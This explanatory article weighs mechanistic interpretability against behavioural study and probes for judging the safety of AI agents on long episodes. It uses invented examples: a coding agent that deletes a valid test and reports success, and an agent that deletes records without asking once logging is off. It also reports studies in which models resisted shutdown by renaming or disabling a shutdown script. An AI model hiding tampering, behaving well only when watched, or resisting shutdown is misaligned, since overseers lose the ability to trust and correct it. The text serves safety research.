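# Whether safety questions about AI agents' long episodes call for mechanistic study, or for behavioural study and probes

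## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is a large language model that takes an instruction, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Many safety questions about agents concern the whole run, and researchers disagree about how to answer them. Some say they can settle most of these questions with little effort by reading the record of the run, rerunning the agent with altered instructions and training simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. Others say that only an account of the model's internal mechanism, which the field of mechanistic interpretability aims to provide, will hold up in long and unfamiliar situations.

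An invented example makes the terms easier to introduce. A company gives a coding agent a bug to fix. At step 60 the agent runs the project's tests, sees one fail, and writes in its reasoning that the test looks outdated. It then tries other things until step 140, when it deletes the failing test. At step 200 it reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass.

An episode is the whole run, from first instruction to last action. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and tool results. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) defines the agent's history at step *t* as *H*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where *o*₀ is the original instruction, the later *o*'s are observations such as tool results, and the *a*'s are the agent's own reasoning steps and tool calls. The agent chooses its next action based on this history, so the remark from step 60 is part of the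 model's input at step 140 unless someone has trimmed the history in between.

No single step here reveals the problem. Programmers often delete outdated tests, and the final report is literally true because the remaining tests pass. Only someone who reads steps 60, 140 and 200 together can see that the agent may have removed a valid test without disclosing it. A safety question whose answer depends on several steps in this way is a trajectory-level question. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that explaining what an agent did requires reasoning over the trajectory, not just inspecting the final response.

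This section separates four such questions because a method can be good at answering one and useless for another. The detection question is whether the agent removed a valid test and concealed the removal. The prediction question arises earlier, say at step 139, when an operator could still stop the run and wants to know whether the agent is about to do this.

The explanation question is why the agent behaved as it did. Perhaps it took an instruction to get the tests passing as permission to remove some. Perhaps it came to treat the guess at step 60 as fact because the guess stayed in the history. Or training may have rewarded passing tests, and the model learned to get that result by any means. A clearer instruction would correct the misunderstanding but might do little to change a habit learned in training. The transfer question is whether the agent would do something similar in an untested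 setting, such as when a safety check fails in a payroll system after 2,000 steps.

### Three ways to study the deleted test

A behavioural study uses only inputs, outputs and written reasoning. The researcher reads the trajectory, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers), and finds the remark at step 60. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of this general type, breaks coding agents' trajectories down into thoughts, actions and results.

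Behavioural study also includes experiments. The researcher can restore the episode to step 139, continue it fifty times, and count the deletions, then repeat this with the remark cut from the history or with an added sentence that forbids deleting tests. If the count falls sharply, that is causal evidence, obtained without examining the model's internals. This approach has two weaknesses. The chain of thought may leave out what drove the choice, and the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use.

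The other two approaches need the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to read off some property. For the deleted test, the researcher would collect many episodes, label the steps that came just before an agent tampered with tests, record the activations at those steps and at harmless ones, and fit the classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum, usually in logistic form:

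*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that tampering is about to happen. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best fit the labels.

The probe might return 0.9 at step 139, and the operator might have a rule to halt any episode that scores above 0.8. Studies of probes often report two measures of quality. AUROC (also written AUC) is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags, which matters a good deal when an episode has 200 steps and each could trigger a false alarm. Neither measure shows what the probe is detecting. It may be detecting long stretches of error messages that happened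 to precede tampering in the training episodes. The probe would then fail under distribution shift, which means that the cases it is used on differ from those it was built on.

A mechanistic study identifies the internal parts that produce a behaviour and tests how they affect one another. These parts are mostly attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and feed-forward networks, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes as detecting repeated patterns in the text. A finished account of the deleted test might be that certain heads at step 140 fetch the remark from step 60, an internal representation of "obsolete" becomes active, and later layers turn it into the delete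 command.

Researchers often look for a representation of a concept such as "obsolete" with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to approximate each activation list as a sum, *h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. It has a very large set of directions *d*, but only a few of the strengths *f* are above zero at any one time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope that a person can tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is active. An SAE learns its features from a body of text, so a concept that was rare in that text may have no feature of its own.

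Activation patching tests whether a component of a model affects its output. The researcher takes two runs that differ in one respect, such as the same prompt with and without the remark about the outdated test, then copies one component's activations from the first run into the second and measures how much the probability of the delete command changes. A large change indicates that the component carries relevant information, and no change suggests that the information travels elsewhere. Repeating this over many layers and positions shows where the model carries the information that affects the decision. The method requires two runs similar enough to compare.

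### Where steering belongs

Steering changes what the model does by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. The activations *h* become *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. The direction can come from an SAE feature or from the weights *w* of a trained probe. Suppose a researcher subtracts the tampering probe's direction at step 139 and the agent does not tamper with the test. This experiment shows that the direction influences tampering, whereas the probe had shown only that the two are correlated. It does not show which components produce the direction or which ones act on it afterwards.

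Steering therefore falls between a probe and a full trace, and much of the dispute is about whether its successes count as mechanistic. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, defines a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, and mediators as the points in between. By that definition, a steering success establishes one mediator but leaves the rest of the chain unknown.

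Other sources use these terms more loosely. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, list probes and steering vectors among the tools of mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead classifies steering as work that uses a model's internals to control it without aiming to understand it. A participant in the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* likewise welcomed methods that use internals but added that they "aren't mech interp". Sources differ even on where patching belongs. *Conversable Complexity* discusses it alongside methods that trace an output to parts of the input, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it with circuit analysis.

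The definition of "mechanistic" matters because one author can count an experiment as a success for mechanistic work while another counts the same experiment as proof that simple tools suffice. The strict definition is more useful, because if all work that involves activations is mechanistic, there is hardly anything left to disagree about.

### The positions and who holds them

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its guiding aim. It advises other researchers to start with the simplest and least laborious method that might work. This could be prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes, steering, or prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. If these fail, researchers can try more elaborate methods, but should show that they work on a concrete task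 with a checkable result. What counts as simple depends on the tools a laboratory already has, and the team would routinely trace circuits where the tools for it exist. It wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among many, but says it no longer considers work with internals inherently rigorous. In the case of the deleted test, a researcher who followed this advice would read the trajectory, change the prompt, and stop there if the change settled the matter. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* calls this outlook "pragmatic" and names Neel Nanda as its advocate.

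The critics of that turn want deeper understanding, though for different reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the team that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have stated the practical use of the greatest ones beforehand. According to *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Leo Gao defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour (it disappears if they are removed and remains if only they are kept), because he expects understanding of that depth to carry over when the model changes. Kästner and Crook (2024) made a philosophical version of the case before the DeepMind announcement. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, they object that the usual divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI does not show people how a trained system works as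 a whole, and they hold that safety requires this understanding.

These arguments concern AI models in general. In a position paper about agents specifically, Mohamed Aghzal, Gregory Stein and Ziyu Yao of George Mason University and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University call for mechanistic study but say that its current tools fall short. They separate surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, in which each output may look fine and the error lies in what the model decided to do. The deleted test is a trajectory-level failure, since the delete command at step 140 is well formed.

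They argue that mechanistic tools were developed on tasks with three convenient properties that agents' tasks lack. First, a few components and a few positions in the text account for the behaviour. In a short sentence about keys and a cabinet, a researcher can point to the word that decides whether the verb is singular or plural, but a history of 139 steps may contain no such word. Second, there is a stable baseline for comparison, which patching needs. An agent's context grows with every step, and its environment changes. The bad decision may also have come long before the visible failure, so a researcher who patches at step 140 would be looking in the wrong place. Third, the model can be treated as a closed system. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a web agent that visits a site before and after an update. The same internal computation can lead to different outcomes because the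 site has changed.

Aghzal and colleagues agree that behavioural study is necessary but argue against relying on it alone. They say it shows that agents fail and when, but not why at the level of the computation, and that an evaluation can easily miss a rare failure. If researchers knew which components a model uses to commit to a plan, they could monitor those components and step in early. This objection is stronger against studies that only count failures than against the rerun experiments described above, which give a kind of explanation in terms of the prompt and the history. Much of the dispute is about how often a safety decision needs more than that.

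The same group, Aghzal, Geva, Stein and Yao, has since connected the two approaches in *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution*, a 2026 preprint written with Wajih Ul Hassan. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, summarise the preprint as arguing that explaining agents takes several levels of attribution, which combine behavioural analysis with mechanistic interpretability. They present their own case study as work on the mechanistic level. Friedman and Duede (2026) approach interpretability's dependence on behaviour from philosophy in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

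Some people doubted the mechanistic programme from early on. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning safety researcher, left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda he co-wrote, and repeated his doubts when the DeepMind team announced its change of course. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people cannot explain in detail how they reach their own decisions, and that the most advanced models are now comparably complex. It adds that researchers are assuming a model reasons in steps a human could understand, and that a description of a terabyte-sized model short enough to understand may have to leave out most of what the model does. Someone who accepts this argument would not expect better tools for studying agents to solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in the models themselves.

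The parties disagree less than these labels suggest. The DeepMind team and the George Mason group both think full mechanistic accounts are currently out of reach, and both would read the transcript. Hardly anyone proposes tracing a circuit as the first step in detection. The parties disagree about explanation and transfer, and about whether the missing tools are worth building.

### What would count as evidence

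*The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* says the dispute persists because there is no agreed end goal. Questions about episodes at least have a workable standard of success. Anyone who can explain why the agent deleted the test should be able to predict what it will do when the circumstances change, and someone can then check the prediction by changing them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation on this principle. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find out what the behaviour depends on. Other AI agents, some with interpretability tools and some with only the transcript, then try to predict the results of those edits.

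Behavioural study would gain support from repeated real cases in which someone read the transcript, named a cause, changed the prompt to address it and saw the behaviour stop. Probes would gain support if their scores stayed reliable on tasks, prompt formats and episode lengths absent from the training data, with a false-positive rate acceptable to an operator. If people with access to the internals repeatedly did no better in contests than people with only the transcript, the extra effort of studying the internals would be hard to justify.

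Mechanistic study has to provide information that the transcript could not. A researcher would trace the deletion to particular components, and use the trace to predict that the agent will also switch off a failing safety check once its history passes a certain length. The prediction would then have to come true where neither people reading the transcript nor researchers using probes had predicted this. Such comparisons are easier to score with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw or hidden goal, so that whoever set the problem knows the right answer.

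Some results will not help settle the dispute. A probe that does well on episodes like those in its training set provides evidence about detection, but leaves open whether it would work on different episodes. If a current circuit method fails on an agent, the failure is consistent with both the view at AI Frontiers that there may be no short explanation and the view of Aghzal and colleagues that the method needs extending. Only trying an extended method on the same sort of episode could begin to show which view is right.

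## Does knowing the mechanism help predict behaviour in new situations?

The case for mechanistic study is strongest on transfer questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of what the field has yet to solve, puts the claim in strong form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios without understanding its internals difficult and "arguably impossible". The argument behind that claim has four steps:

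1. Tests sample only some of the situations an agent will meet.
2. Two different internal rules can produce the same behaviour in every one of those tests and different behaviour elsewhere.
3. Long episodes reach states that no test covered, because every tool result adds to the history and changes what the agent reads next.
4. So only knowledge of the rule itself tells anyone what the agent will do in those states.

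Suppose a company tests two agents that manage its customer database and instructs both to ask a person before deleting records. Agent A asks because it was told to, while Agent B asks because it expects someone to check the log. Logging is on throughout testing, so each agent asks every time for 3,000 episodes. The company then gives them an overnight migration, and at step 900 a tool result shows that logging is off until morning. Agent A still asks and waits for an answer, but Agent B deletes the records without asking.

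If neither agent wrote down its reason, the test transcripts look the same. A correct account of the mechanism would distinguish the agents, because a representation of whether anyone will check affects the decision to ask only in agent B.

### What 3,000 clean episodes establish

A clean test record rules out less than people may expect, even when the tests resemble real use. Let *p* be the true chance that an episode contains a failure. If episodes are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

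(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.001. The true rate may be zero, but the tests do not rule out a rate of about 1,000 failures per million episodes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean episodes.

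This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If the 3,000 episodes consist of 30 tasks run 100 times each, and failure depends almost entirely on the task, the effective sample is closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%.

The bound also doesn't apply under distribution shift. Suppose 2% of real episodes include a stretch with logging off, and none of the tests did. Agent B could then fail in all of those episodes, or 20,000 in a million. Its clean test record would be no evidence against this, and neither would another 100,000 clean tests with logging on.

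Better sampling solves part of the problem. If the company had picked its 3,000 test episodes at random from real work, logging would have been off in about 60, and agent B would almost certainly have deleted records in some of them. Random sampling helps much less when the dangerous state is rare. If it occurs in one real episode in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including it. Testers then have to think of the state themselves and create it deliberately.

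### Telling two rules apart from the outside

Experiments confirm that different rules can pass the same tests. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. A model could learn a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which also requires that no closing bracket comes before its opening partner. Either rule would classify every training example correctly, because each string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

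The researchers then tried 1,000 strings like `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, and others rejected most of them. A small third group judged them by the first bracket alone. This is surprising because a model that did so on the training strings would have got half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect a circuit left over from early in training, which the model had learned to suppress only on familiar strings, so no test on those strings would have revealed it.

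This supports the second step of the argument, but the researchers found out which rule each model followed through a behavioural test, by running the models on strings where the rules disagree. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar test on models trained on data in which certain tokens tended to fill certain roles. The test prompts reversed this pairing. A model that relied on token statistics should fail on the reversed prompts, while one that had learned the general rule should be unaffected. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if the pairing had held without exception in training. Models with a larger vocabulary did well however strong the pairing had been.

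A tester could tell agents A and B apart in the same way, by keeping the instruction and switching logging off. This test needs no access to the agents' internals, but someone has to suspect that logging matters.

Behavioural researchers can also propose rules that apply beyond the cases they have observed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model in which a hidden quantity, the strength of a language model's belief, accounts for both its probability estimates and its decisions. The researchers fitted the statistical model to one kind of response and used it to predict the other. They also used it to predict responses under framings and in subject areas left out of the fit. The more capable language models approximately followed a rule of acting whenever their belief passed a threshold. For less capable ones, the relationship between belief and action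 was noisy, and predictions in the new settings were significantly less accurate.

The fourth step of the argument therefore claims too much. Predicting behaviour in a new state requires some general rule, but people can infer a rule from behaviour and test it on new cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, accepts that results on a finite test set do not settle which mechanism produced a behaviour. It still treats behavioural methods as essential, partly for deciding which behaviours to investigate more deeply. The behavioural approach is weakest when nobody has thought of the rule, as with the first-bracket rule before Li and colleagues ran their tests on unfamiliar strings.

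### Mechanisms also come from a sample

Mechanistic accounts also have a sampling problem. Researchers find a circuit by running the model and confirm it by intervening, but they do both on only some inputs. The circuit is usually only part of the model's computation, and the model may rely on another part in a new setting.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, models' internals helped predict behaviour that tests on familiar strings could not reveal. The team looked for attention heads that kept track of brackets in the wrong order. Models that had such a head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The team found a similar result in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

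The causal evidence was much less consistent. The researchers erased the attention patterns in the bracket models by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On familiar strings, average accuracy fell by only 0.6%. On unfamiliar strings the effect was substantial, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Erasing the pattern of one type of order-tracking head made models worse at the nesting rule, as one would expect if the head implemented it, but erasing the pattern of another type made them better. A quarter of the heads of this second type also attended to different brackets when the strings were unfamiliar.

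A researcher who had run the intervention only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered. This result is awkward for supporters of mechanistic study, who usually regard interventions as stronger evidence than correlations, because here the correlation predicted behaviour on new inputs better. The setting was also favourable, since Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to compare. Someone investigating a deployed agent usually has one model and no list of rules.

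A proof would not rely on samples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses the hope of showing that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly, and the related idea of proving that a property holds for every input in a given distribution. According to the paper, current methods are far from being able to verify large, general systems in this way. Researchers have proved accuracy bounds for a one-layer transformer on a synthetic task, but with great difficulty.

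### When a known mechanism did predict errors

A less demanding use of mechanisms has had some success in a full-sized language model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing how a model solves a task on familiar prompts helps predict when it will get altered prompts wrong. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One, PriceTag, asks whether an item costs between two given amounts. Earlier researchers had proposed and checked a mechanism for this task, in which the model compares the price with each limit and answers yes if the price falls between them.

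Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts by finding where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison. The researchers learn a set of directions *Q* in the activations such that patching along those directions alone, from one prompt into another, changes the answer in the way the proposed mechanism predicts. In symbols,

*h*(new) = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *h*(original) + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *h*(other)

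where *I* is the identity matrix, so everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was.

To judge the model's answer to an altered prompt, they copy the prompt's activations along those directions into several familiar prompts whose answers they have already checked. In the simplest case, they count how often the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the altered prompt. A high count suggests that the intermediate result determined that answer, so they predict that the answer is correct. A low count suggests that something incidental in the altered prompt influenced the answer.

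Huang and colleagues altered each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typing errors or translating the names. They chose alterations that made the model less accurate, and built test sets in which half of its answers were wrong. For comparison, they used the model's own confidence (the probability it gave its answer) and ordinary probes trained to recognise correct answers. The table below gives the AUROC scores for one alteration of each task, with the best-scoring variant in the confidence column.

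| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Picking the right name in a sentence, names in another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
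| Following an instruction, prompt rephrased | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Knowing the mechanism gave no consistent advantage on unaltered prompts. On the price task, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while the simulation lost only about 0.05. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Knowing the mechanism also helped in placing ordinary probes. On the task with translated names, a probe on the activations that carried the intermediate result scored 0.806, while one on the last token scored 0.607.

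This is good evidence that mechanistic knowledge can carry over to new inputs, though the carry-over depends on conditions that agents rarely meet. Researchers first have to propose a mechanism. On the multiple-choice exam, where the researchers knew little beyond how a model handles the question format, the gain over using the model's confidence alone was small. All the prompts were single questions with a right answer, and the alterations did not change the task.

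The method also detects a different kind of failure from agent B's. When agent B deletes the records, the mechanism that made it ask for permission in the tests is still running, but it gives a different result because one of its inputs, the expectation of a check, has changed. A researcher who confirmed that the usual mechanism was at work would see nothing wrong unless their account of the mechanism included that input. To discover that input by swapping activations, the researcher would need prompts in which the instruction is present and the agent does not expect a check. Anyone with such prompts could run the agent on them and watch what it does.

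### The failed prediction about sparse autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether a probe built on a few features from a sparse autoencoder would hold up better in new settings than an ordinary linear probe. They expected it would, because a probe limited to a few readable concepts would be less able to learn coincidences in its training data.

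The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The team trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. They made the test set harder by including two kinds of jailbreak (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capitals.

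The ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar examples, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new data, so the SAE itself had lost some of the relevant information.

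Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across many more tasks. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and compared SAE probes with standard methods when data was scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the inputs changed. In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes to the standard methods and choosing among them all on validation data did not improve results on average. On eight datasets with changed inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression.

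They also tried to repair the probes by interpreting their features and removing the less relevant ones. For a probe that detected the phrase "living room", one language model described the eight main features and another ranked them by relevance. A feature for mentions of living rooms came first, and one for materials in scientific experiments came last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024, and the same treatment raised it by 0.052 on a dataset about logical entailment. Being able to read the features therefore helped somewhat, but not enough to make SAE probes the better choice overall. Smith and colleagues also found SAE features useful for checking their data. Through one feature, they discovered that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. They removed such differences before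 training, which also helped the ordinary probe.

How much these results count against the general argument is debatable. Smith and colleagues later wrote that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe in new settings. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, and an interpretable feature can match it by coincidence as easily as any other pattern can. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones have not been.

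Neither team traced a mechanism. An SAE probe is a classifier fitted to labels, with more readable inputs. The results are therefore evidence against the belief that readable internals will automatically generalise better, but weaker evidence about traced mechanisms. They are also compatible with the findings of Huang and colleagues, who predicted errors in altered prompts from activations they had shown, by intervention, to affect the answer. The SAE teams chose features because their strength differed between positive and negative examples, which does not show that the model uses them.

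### Newer tests, and whether any used agents

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (September 2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. Using a fast approximation of activation patching, they identified the 1% of feed-forward units that contributed most to each model's answers in digits. They called these units the numeric circuit and measured how much each model used them for sums in words.

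Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. The circuit also helped to predict individual answers, mainly the wrong ones. A model that barely used its numeric circuit almost always got the sum wrong, but one that used it might still fail for other reasons.

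A much simpler measure predicted correctness as well as the circuit did, or better. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models studied, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. In English, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. The circuit added some information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat trained probes without needing labelled answers. But anyone who only wanted to know which answers to distrust would start with entropy. De Varda and colleagues also point out that they know which units the model uses but not what those units compute, so the circuit gives them a statistical prediction rather than an understanding of the rule.

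*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a harder version of this task. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and predict whether it would still solve altered versions. The organisers tested two baselines on one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A simple probe reached up to 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached up to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error are wide (about 7.5 and 10 percentage points), and neither method relies on a traced mechanism. These results show that the task is hard for simple methods, which leaves room for a mechanistic method to do better.

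Huang and colleagues, both SAE teams, and de Varda and colleagues all tested internals on single prompts, not on agents. Tracing a decision through a long, changing episode is harder still. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) has nine evaluations, which cover policy violations and misaligned behaviour by agents, among other things. But it compares only behavioural forecasts, such as asking a model how it would behave and measuring its behaviour on newly generated scenarios that resemble the real ones. It therefore shows that researchers can test predictions about agents' behaviour, but does not test whether knowing the mechanism would improve those predictions.

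Agent B would be hardest to catch with behavioural tests if it could recognise when a test was staged. If testers switched off logging but the agent inferred that they were still watching, it would keep asking for permission. No number of such tests would distinguish it from agent A, so a researcher would have good reason to examine its internals. Even then, the researcher might not need a complete account of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues got useful predictions from one or a few intermediate results, and for agent B the result that matters is whether it expects a check.

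## Behavioural experiments: reading transcripts, changing prompts and rerunning episodes

Rerunning the coding agent with and without its remark about the failing test, as described earlier, is one part of a longer procedure:

1. Read several transcripts of the same task and note what the agent wrote about the test before deleting it.
2. Write down rival explanations, such as a misread instruction and too much trust in the guess at step 60.
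3. Find a change for which the explanations predict different results. Telling the agent that it may report failing tests should reduce deletions under the first explanation and do little under the second.
4. Run the episode many times with the change and many times without it, and leave everything else alone.
5. Compare the deletion rates, then read the new transcripts, because the agent may have stopped deleting tests and started rewriting them.

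The repetition is necessary because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt leads to different episodes. If the two versions produce the behaviour at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ over *n* runs each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 · √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

For rates near one half, that comes to about 20 percentage points with 50 runs of each version and about 4 points with 1,000.

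### Why Gemini avoided shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Two possible explanations were a drive to survive and ambiguous instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested these against each other on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

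They rebuilt Palisade's environment from its published transcripts. Gemini works at a command line, and the user tells it to keep running `./next_task`, which returns maths problems, until it gets "Done". Gemini must then submit all its answers. The third time it runs the command, it gets a problem and a notice that the next call will shut it down. If it follows the user's instruction and runs the command again, it will be shut down before it can submit its answers.

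Gemini made that next call immediately in 7% of 1,000 episodes. In the others it tried to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script, among other things. When the user's message warned of a possible shutdown and told Gemini to comply, the rate rose to 84%. In some of the remaining episodes, Gemini tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it.

The researchers then read Gemini's reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task or at least keep its progress. This suggested that Gemini had two instructions from the same user and no clear indication of which took priority. The researchers rewrote the user's message to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else.

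| Version of the episode | Gemini's compliance over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clarified that shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Same clarification, and Gemini learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because a survival drive should have been visible when the threat grew, and whether the maths was finished should not have mattered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each.

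The 7% figure depends on a strict definition of compliance. A model that looked around briefly before complying counts as non-compliant, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clarified message also told Gemini to keep calling `./next_task`, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

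A third explanation is that Gemini treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. In 89% of the non-compliant episodes with a warning, its output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. A clear order of precedence would discourage that reading as well, so the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from confusion.

Palisade got a less complete result from similar edits. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its most explicit prompt instructed models to allow the shutdown and added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found it less effective than their own wording. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen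 models and again finds that wording affects resistance. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

The DeepMind study answered an explanation question by showing that Gemini's behaviour in this environment depended on unclear priorities, and that the evidence for a survival drive was weak. The study left the transfer question open, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance could return in a modified environment. Even in this environment, by the calculation in the previous section, 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

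In the discussion under the post, a critic and one of the researchers disagreed about what models would do with other goals and other instructions. The critic argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this view, Gemini had followed that reasoning, and the clarified instruction had only outweighed it. Developers could patch each case this way, but they could not list every harmful action that might help with some goal. The researcher replied that a model which adopts the goal in its prompt is much safer than one with a goal of its own, since people can add constraints to the prompt. Both sides accepted the compliance rates, so more runs of the maths task would not resolve their disagreement.

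### Rerunning from one sentence

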